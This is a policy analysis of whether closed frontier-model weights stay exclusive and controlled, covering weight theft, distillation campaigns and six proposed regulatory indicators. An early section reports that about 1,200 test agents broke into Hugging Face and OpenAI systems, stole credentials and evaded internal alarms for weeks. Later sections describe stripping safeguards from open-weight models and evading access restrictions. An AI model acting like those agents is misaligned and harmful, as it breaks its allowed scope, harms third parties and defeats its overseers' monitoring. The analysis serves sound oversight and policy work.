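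METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each a separate run of a model, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack, whose main target was the hosting site Hugging Face.

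According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys for its internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private test data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on the site.

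Other agents attacked OpenAI itself, and on 19 July they gained full administrator control of a research cluster that ran the virtual computers used in testing. They also obtained access tokens for the services that manage OpenAI's cloud passwords and permissions.

OpenAI's account of what the agents reached does not mention model weights, but it also does not say the weights were out of reach. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the prototype's whole family of models and locked down their weights, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It moved the weights into restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. These steps would make sense either to prevent theft or simply to stop anyone from running a dangerous model again. METR's investigation did not cover the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so it does not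 establish whether the agents reached the weights.

Even if the agents had reached the weights, they would have had to move far more data than they did. The model in Brown and colleagues' example is about 5,000 times the size of that 731-megabyte file, and would still be about 300 times its size if the model were compressed 16-fold. The agents were also trying to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to copy themselves.

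The incident is more worrying for what it shows about detection. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and getting onto the internet. An alarm went off on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The alarm that led OpenAI to stop them came eleven days later, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. In the text-and-images example, a thief would need only seven days to steal a model compressed 16-fold. Staff had received several accurate warnings, but the leaders responsible for security didn't understand them, which is close to the failure of feedback that Leveson describes.

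OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened.

OpenAI also expects other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If they do, a criminal group could attempt attacks that once required a state's hackers. A developer that didn't improve its defences would then fall to a lower level on RAND's scale, which is based on the attackers a developer can stop. The spread of hacking ability could therefore lead to the theft of other models' weights. Defenders have the same tools and more access to their own systems, and OpenAI has used its models to search for flaws in its infrastructure. It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

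### Why silence proves little

The lack of any confirmed theft is much better evidence against a public leak than against a secret theft. If somebody had posted the weights of a leading closed model, thousands of people would have downloaded them and the news would have spread within hours, as it did with LLaMA. A spy agency that stole them would try hard to hide the theft.

RAND says that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. A developer that discovers a theft may keep quiet, since the state laws on frontier AI generally require a report only if harm follows. OpenAI did not publicly disclose a smaller breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from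 employees' discussions. The company told its staff that April, but the public learned of the breach from The New York Times in July 2024. The newspaper reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models.

A lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen frontier weights. Suppose a regulator initially sees a 30% chance that a state has stolen them, and a 20% chance that the public would hear about such a theft. If no theft is reported, the regulator's estimate should fall only to (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%. Both starting figures are guesses, but the drop will be small for anyone who thinks a successful theft would usually stay secret.

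### Who would want a stolen model?

Many thieves could afford to run the 3.6-terabyte model. At about $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures for its work on GLM-5.3, the 45 chips would cost $90 an hour, or roughly $65,000 a month. A successful ransomware gang could pay that. The gang could not serve millions of customers, but it would only need capacity for its own attacks.

Criminals still have less reason to steal weights than the price suggests. They would have to defeat the developer's security, and they can already download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, for free. A closed model is worth stealing only for what open-weight models can't yet do, and the recent lags between closed and open-weight releases suggest that much of this advantage disappears within a year.

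An intelligence service has good reasons to steal a model's weights. Its hackers could use the copy without the developer's supervision, and a few months' lead in finding software flaws could be very valuable to a state. Its analysts could also study the copy for weaknesses that would work against the version everyone else uses. But ordinary criminals would still not have their own copy, so rules requiring developers to supervise their customers would do some good.

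A rival developer that stole weights would save the cost of a training run and could learn from them how the model was built. But it could not easily sell access to the stolen model without risking exposure. Training its own model on the other company's outputs is less dangerous and requires no access to the weights. American agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

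## Can a model's abilities be copied while its weights stay closed?

A company that can't get a model's weights can still use distillation, which means asking the model questions and training its own model on the answers. The original developer's weights stay secret, but it may lose exclusivity because another company's model can now do some of the same things. If that company publishes its weights, as several Chinese developers do, everyone else can have those abilities too.

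### From questions to a new model

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. When Google researchers developed the technique in 2015, they used the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible output, which carry more information than the single right answer. Closed models usually return only text, so a company that distils a rival's model typically works like this:

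1. It gets access to the teacher, often through many accounts.
2. It sends a large number of tasks in the areas where it wants to improve, such as programming.
3. It saves the answers and, if it can get it, the reasoning that led to them.
4. It throws out poor answers and cleans up the rest.
5. It fine-tunes the student on what remains, adjusting the weights so that the student becomes more likely to produce similar text.

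The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because a worked solution to a hard mathematics problem gives the student something to imitate at every step. The student learns little from the answer alone about how to solve the next problem. The teacher can also score the student's attempts at a task, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Distillation is an ordinary part of AI development. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash. Companies also distil each other's models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

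### What the student learns

Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model this way. The distiller still needs chips, engineers and a student model already trained on a great deal of other text. In the largest campaign disclosed so far, Alibaba allegedly collected 151 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, less than 1% of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained Qwen3. But a small amount of late training can change a model's abilities a lot, as DeepSeek showed when it turned V3 into R1.

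Skills that a model displays in its text, such as reasoning and coding, seem to transfer well. The gains may also extend beyond the subjects in the questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own experiments, distillation could help a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contained little about either. If so, a developer can't fully protect a dangerous ability by refusing questions about it, because the student can combine better general reasoning with knowledge it already has.

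Distillation transfers safeguards badly. Training on a closed model's answers doesn't copy the filters that run around it, and the student's developer has little reason to keep refusals in the training data. The developer can add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the student's weights, anyone can remove them.

### The campaigns that developers disclosed

In February 2026 the three leading American developers described attempts to distil their models. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported that attempts to distil Gemini had increased over the previous year. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) summarises both disclosures.

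The most detailed account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

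By September the numbers were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026, and when they took place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
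| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |

The campaigns covered different periods, so their totals are hard to compare. DeepSeek's averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average if Moonshot's campaign lasted the full three months. The counts are Anthropic's own. It attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using evidence such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check most of this.

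Anthropic says that two of the companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The forwarding could distort measurements of the lag, since someone testing Kimi through Moonshot's service might unknowingly have tested Claude. Testers who run the published weights elsewhere avoid the problem. A seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors, so it could train on Claude's answers without holding the accounts that produced them.

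Z.AI's campaign before the release of GLM-5.3 is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says Z.AI tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. Restricting access to a model and blocking dangerous answers therefore seem to hinder distillation, but one developer's restrictions do less if a competitor offers a comparable model.

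### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*).

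Fable had been on sale for only about 18 days before K3's launch, because Anthropic had to switch it off for much of June, so it almost certainly came too late to shape K3's pretraining. Moonshot still had time to gather data for fine-tuning, and at its average rate could have collected about 4.5 million exchanges. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign describes traffic mostly to Opus models and doesn't mention Fable, but the government may have had other evidence.

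Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) wrote *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, four days before the planned release of K3's weights, and no later reply appears to be public. China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That interval makes it less likely that a Chinese model draws heavily on the latest American one, but Chinese developers could have been distilling earlier American models for months.

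In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) repeated the claim about Fable and K3 and extended the accusations to six companies. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. They may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the dates still don't fit. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model under a permissive licence.

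Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table", Uren reported. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress was considering narrower measures, including a Senate defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from using many Chinese models and other models substantially derived from them, including through distillation. The administration also had reason to be cautious because it was defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot, as Axios noted in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

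### Whether distillation is theft

American officials describe distillation as stealing technology. Sokhansanj, writing in July, argues that it mostly doesn't count as theft under the law. Distillers don't copy the developer's code, and American copyright doesn't protect text that an AI system wrote without enough human authorship. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. He thinks developers have a better case against distillers for using false identities and evading bans, which might break American computer crime law.

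He acknowledged that the trade secret argument would be stronger if distillers could get a model's full private reasoning, but said there was no evidence that they could. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot, DeepSeek and others had extracted reasoning that it hides from customers. If that is accurate, his main objection to calling distillation theft is weaker in those cases, but it still holds for distillation that uses only ordinary answers.

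Even the largest campaign to copy a model's abilities would probably not count as theft of weights under state laws on frontier AI, because no weights leave the developer's systems. A regulator that relied on reports of stolen weights could therefore conclude that the premise still held while other companies copied the capability it was worried about.

### How much distillation explains

The scale of the campaigns shows that Chinese developers find distillation useful, but not how good their models would have been without it. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps Chinese companies keep up but is unlikely to be the primary reason they do, and gives at least as much weight to other factors, including the companies' own research.

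Uren reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't think K3's performance could be "explained away by distillation". This is notable because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has itself complained about distillation. Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's effect, and expects it to matter less as training methods change. That is plausible for programming and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right, so a model can learn from its own attempts without a teacher. But even in those fields, distillers have used Claude to write tasks and clean training data.

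Sokhansanj used DeepSeek as a counterexample because its models were among China's best, yet Anthropic had found only 150,000 exchanges with Claude by February. The 12 million exchanges disclosed in September make this argument much less persuasive for DeepSeek's later models, but they don't show that R1, released in January 2025, depended on Claude.

Nobody outside the companies has measured how much distillation contributes. Just Security favours sanctions but concedes that a campaign's benefit is difficult to measure from outside, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify it. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is the best available evidence that distillation can matter, but it comes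 from a company that wants action against distillers, and it doesn't show how much K3 gained. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development goes well beyond the public evidence.

### What happens when access tightens

If distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress, making it harder should lengthen the lag. Anthropic's new restrictions, which began in late August, are a test of this.

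Programmers who use Claude in their own software receive its reasoning encrypted, and their software sends the reasoning back with the next request so that Claude can continue. Distillers had found that they could make Claude reveal the reasoning by changing the earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company now rejects a request if anything before the reasoning has changed, unless the customer agrees to have the reasoning removed. The rule first applied to accounts created on or after 31 August, and now covers every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On several new models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it, so distillers can't easily move saved conversations to new accounts after a ban.

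Zhou describes further measures, including a detection system with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, lower usage limits for suspicious accounts and tens of thousands of bans. These measures reduce Anthropic's revenue and take up engineering time, and some honest customers have to rewrite their software.

On 12 October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic measured this by the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and distillers can still train on ordinary answers. If Alibaba's total had fallen by 90%, it would still have collected 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic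 attributed to all three companies in February.

The first result is weak evidence against the officials' view. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November, trailed the closed frontier by about a month less than K3 had. But Moonshot could have trained it on data collected before the restrictions, or on answers from other American models. A better test would cover several Chinese releases in 2027, after any stored data has become dated and other American developers have adopted similar defences. Even then, an analyst would have to allow for changes in chip supply, which could also lengthen the lag.

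Comparing abilities would help separate these causes. A shortage of chips should slow progress fairly broadly, while the loss of a teacher model should most affect the skills that distillers targeted, such as coding and long tasks with tools. But the comparison can be hard to interpret. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on a test of browser attacks, although Anthropic saw no attempt to distil Mythos Preview. Z.AI may have reached that level by itself, but it may also have had help from GPT-5.5. The American agencies say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from that model, which scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index.

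A controlled experiment would be more conclusive. Researchers could train two copies of the same base model with equal computing power, using a closed model's answers for only one of them. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, study whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities and whether an open-weight teacher would give the same benefit. The second question matters because anyone can run Kimi K3 as a teacher on their own machines, where no developer can detect the distillation or cut off access.

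## What would show that the premise has failed?

If a disaster were the first sign that the premise had failed, the weights could already be on thousands of machines. In its planning method, RAND recommends choosing warning signs in advance. An American agency and a group of Chinese organisations have each tried to do this for dangerous AI models, with different results.

### What others decided to watch

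In July 2024, a week after Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. It thought the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but wanted the government to be able to impose them later. NTIA's *Recommendations* set out three steps: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act when the risks cross one. For each risk, officials were to choose one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses.

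NTIA emphasised leading indicators because officials can do little about a model after its release. One such indicator is what closed models can do, since open-weight models will probably be able to do the same later. The agency called this lag the "policymaking runway" and told the government to keep measuring it. It also warned that any single measure, such as a model's size, goes out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests, but only the older model was large enough to meet the definition of a dangerous model in the executive order then in force.

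The government has done part of this. NTIA admitted in a 2024 report that officials couldn't yet monitor or respond to many of the risks, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report. But CAISI, which is also in the Commerce Department, now tests leading Chinese models. It concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

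The thresholds and responses are harder to find. Zhang notes that American and British government bodies recognise restricting open-weight releases as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to do it. American officials are measuring how much lead time they have, but have not announced a threshold below which it would be too short.

Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework sets red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied them to current models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication, and found that no model had crossed a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February under the same title.

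Concordia also runs a public monitoring platform, which gives each model a risk index in each of four areas. Its first report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the highest index had risen by 31% for cyberattacks and 38% for biology over a year. In August 2026 Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

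So there was some monitoring, but the index could make an open-weight model look safer than it is. GPT and Claude models consistently had low scores although they were among the most capable, so the scores evidently reflect safeguards. That is reasonable for a closed model, but users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight one.

Tse and colleagues address this problem in the framework that Concordia and Z.AI published in November 2026. They found that many steps in the earlier framework assumed that the developer could restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. For open weights, they recommend setting lower capability thresholds and judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. If a model is found to cross a red line after its release, the only options under the framework are to suspend further releases and leave the response to hosts, users and governments.

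These schemes focus on what models can do and how well their safeguards work. A regulator who relies on the premise also needs to know about thefts of weights, publishers beyond the law's reach, and the cost of running a model.

### Six indicators

The six indicators below and their levels are this reference's own proposal. Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts that are unambiguous and hard to fake, so each level is a number or an event that outsiders could check. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. They were also chosen after most of the evidence had appeared, so the first fair test of them will be the releases of 2027.

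| Indicator | Part of the premise | Weakened | Failed | Reading in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Lag on tests of dangerous ability | Exclusivity | Under 12 months | Under 4 months | Cyber: weakened. Biology: unknown |
| 2. An open-weight model at a level where company policies require secured weights | Exclusivity, custody | It matches a closed model that its developer placed above such a level | It meets the written thresholds of at least two companies | Cyber: weakened. Biology: unknown |
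| 3. Theft or leak of frontier weights, or a security gap | Custody | A developer's security is at least one RAND level below its likely attackers | A confirmed copy is outside the developer's control | Weakened |
| 4. Effort to remove safeguards | Power to intervene | Under $1 million | Under $10,000, or an altered copy is online | Failed |
| 5. Near-frontier models that the rule can't reach or exempts | Accountability | One of the ten best | Five of the ten best | Depends on the rule; US vetting: weakened |
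| 6. Cost of running such a model privately | Power to intervene | Under $100,000 a month | It runs on a home computer costing under $5,000 | Weakened |

Averaging the six readings would be a mistake, because a rule may depend on only one or two parts of the premise. For example, a duty to publish safety tests can still work after every safeguard has failed. An agency should update the readings whenever a new open-weight model takes the lead, since an annual review would be too slow for a lag of about four months.

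### 1. The lag on dangerous abilities

This indicator measures the time between the first closed model reaching a given score on a test of dangerous ability and the first open-weight model reaching it. Officials should run the test on downloaded weights and keep the questions private.

If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than twelve months, ordinary legislation is too slow. New York's RAISE Act will take about that long to go from signature to effect. Quick executive action takes roughly four months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026, Trump signed the order on vetting on 2 June, and officials showed companies the framework on 4 August, 119 days after the model appeared. If open-weight models catch up in less than four months, a government that waits until a new danger appears in a closed model can't respond before the weights of an equally dangerous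 model are public.

In cybersecurity, recent estimates put open-weight models about four to seven months behind the frontier, so exclusivity has weakened. By the release-day method, GLM-5.3 was 133 days behind, only about two weeks longer than the government took to produce its framework. There is no public measurement of the gap in biology, and officials should not take that as reassurance.

The largest source of error is the choice of test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks and by almost seven in simulated networks. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls in a simulated network because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long task going. The distinction matters for forecasting because better software around the model might fix the second problem without a new model.

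### 2. Companies' own thresholds

Leading developers have written policies identifying the model abilities they consider too dangerous to leave unprotected. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. Zhang describes them as nested if-then commitments, under which a company must add particular protections if a model crosses a threshold. Nearly all the policies have thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

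The second indicator applies the same thresholds to open-weight models after testers have removed the safeguards. If a company believes an ability makes weights worth guarding from thieves, that ability is unlikely to be harmless in weights anyone can download. Failure requires crossing two companies' thresholds because one company may have set its own unusually low.

The reading is weaker in cybersecurity. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its closed model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "High" cybersecurity risk in February 2026. Four months later, GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's short tasks. GLM-5.3 is stronger and can turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so it may well meet some of the written thresholds, but no independent body seems to have checked.

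The evidence on biology is suggestive but too thin to support a conclusion. Zhang notes that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical biological know-how, and that the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The test was written, and nobody has published a comparable result for the open-weight models of late 2026.

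Many of these thresholds are hard to test. Meta defines its own by whether a model would substantially contribute to carrying out a catastrophic attack, and two competent teams could easily disagree about that. Even with full access to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang.

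Companies also revise their policies, so an agency should use the wording in force when its rule took effect. Otherwise a company could change the indicator's reading by raising its own threshold. None of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese, so this indicator mostly measures Chinese models against standards that their developers never accepted.

### 3. Theft, leaks and security gaps

Even one confirmed copy of a leading model's weights outside the developer's control would show that custody has failed, because the thief can easily duplicate it and the developer can't take it back. For earlier warning that a theft is likely, a regulator needs to watch for a gap between the RAND security level that a developer claims and the level needed against those who would probably want its model.

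The premise is weakened. No theft of frontier weights has come to light, but no leading developer claims it could stop a state that made stealing them a priority. That would take RAND's security level 5, and Google DeepMind recommends a level about three lower for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction. The gap matters less for a model that no state would try to steal, so the assessment should be based on the developer's best model.

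A regulator whose rule is only about criminals could reasonably discount a theft by an intelligence service.

For some rules, the premise can fail and later hold again. The LLaMA leak of 2023 would have counted as a failure, but within a year or so the leading closed models were much better, so the leak no longer mattered to a rule about frontier models. It would still matter to a rule about something LLaMA could already do.

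The main source of error is unreported theft, since thieves and developers both have reasons to keep a theft secret. A regulator could reduce this error by requiring developers to report every theft they discover, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

### 4. The effort needed to remove safeguards

The fourth indicator is how much a practised team would have to spend to make the best open-weight model comply with at least 90% of clearly harmful requests without making the model less capable.

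Wallace and colleagues assumed that a serious attacker would have a computing budget of a million dollars. A safeguard that costs more than this to remove would stop nearly everyone except states and large companies. If removing it costs less than $10,000, a determined individual can afford to do it. An altered copy on a public website also counts as failure, whatever it cost to make, because anyone can then download it.

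GLM-5.3 meets both conditions for failure. Anthropic removed its refusals for about $4,400, and altered copies were online within days of the release. This is the clearest of the six readings, and nothing suggests that another open-weight developer would have done much better.

The dollar figure may be too high because testers try only a few methods. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers restored supposedly deleted knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. In Epoch AI's browser tests, GLM-5.3 didn't refuse at all, so the cost of removing safeguards was zero. But a low figure can exaggerate the danger if the model doesn't know how to do anything very harmful. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability in larger models. If that continues, an attacker will get more dangerous ability for the same few thousand dollars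 each year.

### 5. Publishers outside the rule

The fifth indicator is the number of models, among the ten highest-scoring on a general index, whose publishers a given rule exempts or can't reach. It has to be calculated separately for each rule.

Even one leading model outside the regulator's supervision weakens accountability if its weights are open, because anyone in the country can download it. At five out of ten, the regulator supervises at most half of the leading models and may learn little from them about the rest. A closed foreign model that is unavailable in the country matters less than one with open weights, so the count should list the two separately.

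According to the September edition of Mozilla's report, the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open-weight. The American vetting framework exempts open-weight models, so at least four of the top ten were outside it. That result weakens the premise, and one more exempt model in the top ten would mean the premise had failed.

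The count would be different for the EU AI Act, which covers foreign publishers and does not exempt open-weight models with systemic risk. For that count, it would be hard to find out how much computing power each developer had used.

This count depends on where the list stops and how many versions of one model each company releases. Counting only each developer's best model would help with the second problem. The September snapshot is also three months old, and Moonshot, Meta and Amazon have published models since then.

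### 6. The cost of running a model privately

The indirect power to intervene that a regulator has through hosting companies disappears when people can run the same model at home.

The measure is the cheapest way to run the best open-weight model without sharing requests with a host. Kimi K3, the most recent Moonshot model with a published size, needs at least eighteen 80-gigabyte chips. At $2 per chip-hour, renting eighteen costs 18 × $2 × 24 × 30, or about $26,000 a month. A mid-sized company or a successful criminal group can pay this, so the premise counts as weakened at any cost under $100,000. It counts as failed when the model can run on a home computer, because a cloud company renting out chips could still ask who the customer is.

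In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that ran on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that ran on one chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found that models on consumer chips catch up within a year. If that also applied to hacking, models on home computers could match Mythos Preview by about April 2027. It may not apply, because small models may do better on general benchmarks than on long, complicated attacks.

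Advertised prices are the most likely source of error. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These differences show how cheaply an attacker could repeat an attempt, but they are based on the developers' list prices. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices on 16 August, but its published weights became no harder to run. An agency should therefore record the hardware a model needs as well as the price of a hosted answer.

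### What the indicators can miss

In its 2024 report, NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after models with the dangerous abilities existed. That problem affects any scheme of this kind, because a test can't detect an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

Hidden theft is the hardest case for these indicators to cover. If a state secretly copied a model last year, the third indicator would still be rated "weakened". The security gap is useful because it doesn't depend on detecting a theft. A regulator who sees a security gap of two or three levels should plan as though a theft may already have happened, at least for rules meant to keep a capability from other states.

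The lag looks smaller than it is because developers often have a model for months before releasing it. The government benefits from those months only if officials see the model before its release.

The White House scheme could in principle provide that early view, because Trump's June order lets developers ask the government to assess models still in development. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it, and a 30-day review just before release would miss most of such a period.

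General indices are misleading because they hide large differences between abilities. Mozilla found that Kimi K3 led a ranking for web page design but trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional office work. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons on that work. Neither result measures the ability to build a weapon.

A general index can't be corrected in one consistent direction, because Epoch AI estimates a larger lag for cyber capabilities than for general ones, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. A regulator concerned about one danger needs a test for that danger, and should use the general index only to decide which models to test first.

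### Applying the indicators to the August 2026 vetting framework

The American vetting framework is a good case because it depends heavily on the premise, but it is hard to assess because the government has kept the text secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in mid-October which models it covered. The discussion below relies on press accounts of the framework and on the public order behind it.

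The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes no distinction between open and closed models. It tells agencies to build a classified test of cyber ability and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are over the threshold. The limit to closed models came from the framework, according to Axios, which also found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". The framework therefore works only if the models worth reviewing are closed and their developers keep control of them until the review ends.

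On the first indicator, the government had very little time. For the level of cyber ability that GLM-5.3 reached, the period in which the framework could rely on closed developers was

133 days of lag − 119 days to produce the framework = 14 days.

The figure is rough because the scores are noisy and GLM-5.3's was a little below Mythos Preview's. The framework doesn't expire after those 14 days, since it follows the leading models, and no open-weight model had matched Fable 5.2 on general ability by early December. Closed developers still have exclusive control of the strongest models, but they have largely lost exclusivity over a capability that was new in the spring.

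The second indicator is hard to apply because the NSA's threshold is classified. If the threshold is near the ability of Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 would be close to it. If it is at the level where OpenAI began taking precautions in February, GLM-5.2 had probably reached it before the framework existed. In that case the government would be reviewing closed models for an ability already present in a model that anyone could download.

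The framework places more emphasis on custody. Axios reports that models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who used them. These measures should help against careless or dishonest insiders, but sharing the model still adds people and systems that a thief could target. The reports don't make clear whether the government receives the weights or only access to them. There is no public sign that anyone has stolen a model through the scheme. On the third indicator, the premise again looks weakened because it depends on the developers' own security.

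A failed reading on safeguards does little harm to the review of closed models, but it undermines the exemption, because officials are exempting from review the models whose safeguards nobody can repair after release.

The fifth indicator shows why removing the exemption would solve only part of the problem. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the framework leaves out the releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Those companies had little reason to take part anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on voluntary cooperation before release. Amazon and Meta, by contrast, could submit an open-weight model while they still had the only copy, and they have business with the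 government to protect.

Accountability is stronger for closed American developers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The June order disclaims mandatory licensing, but companies had good reason to cooperate because they had just watched the government take two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks.

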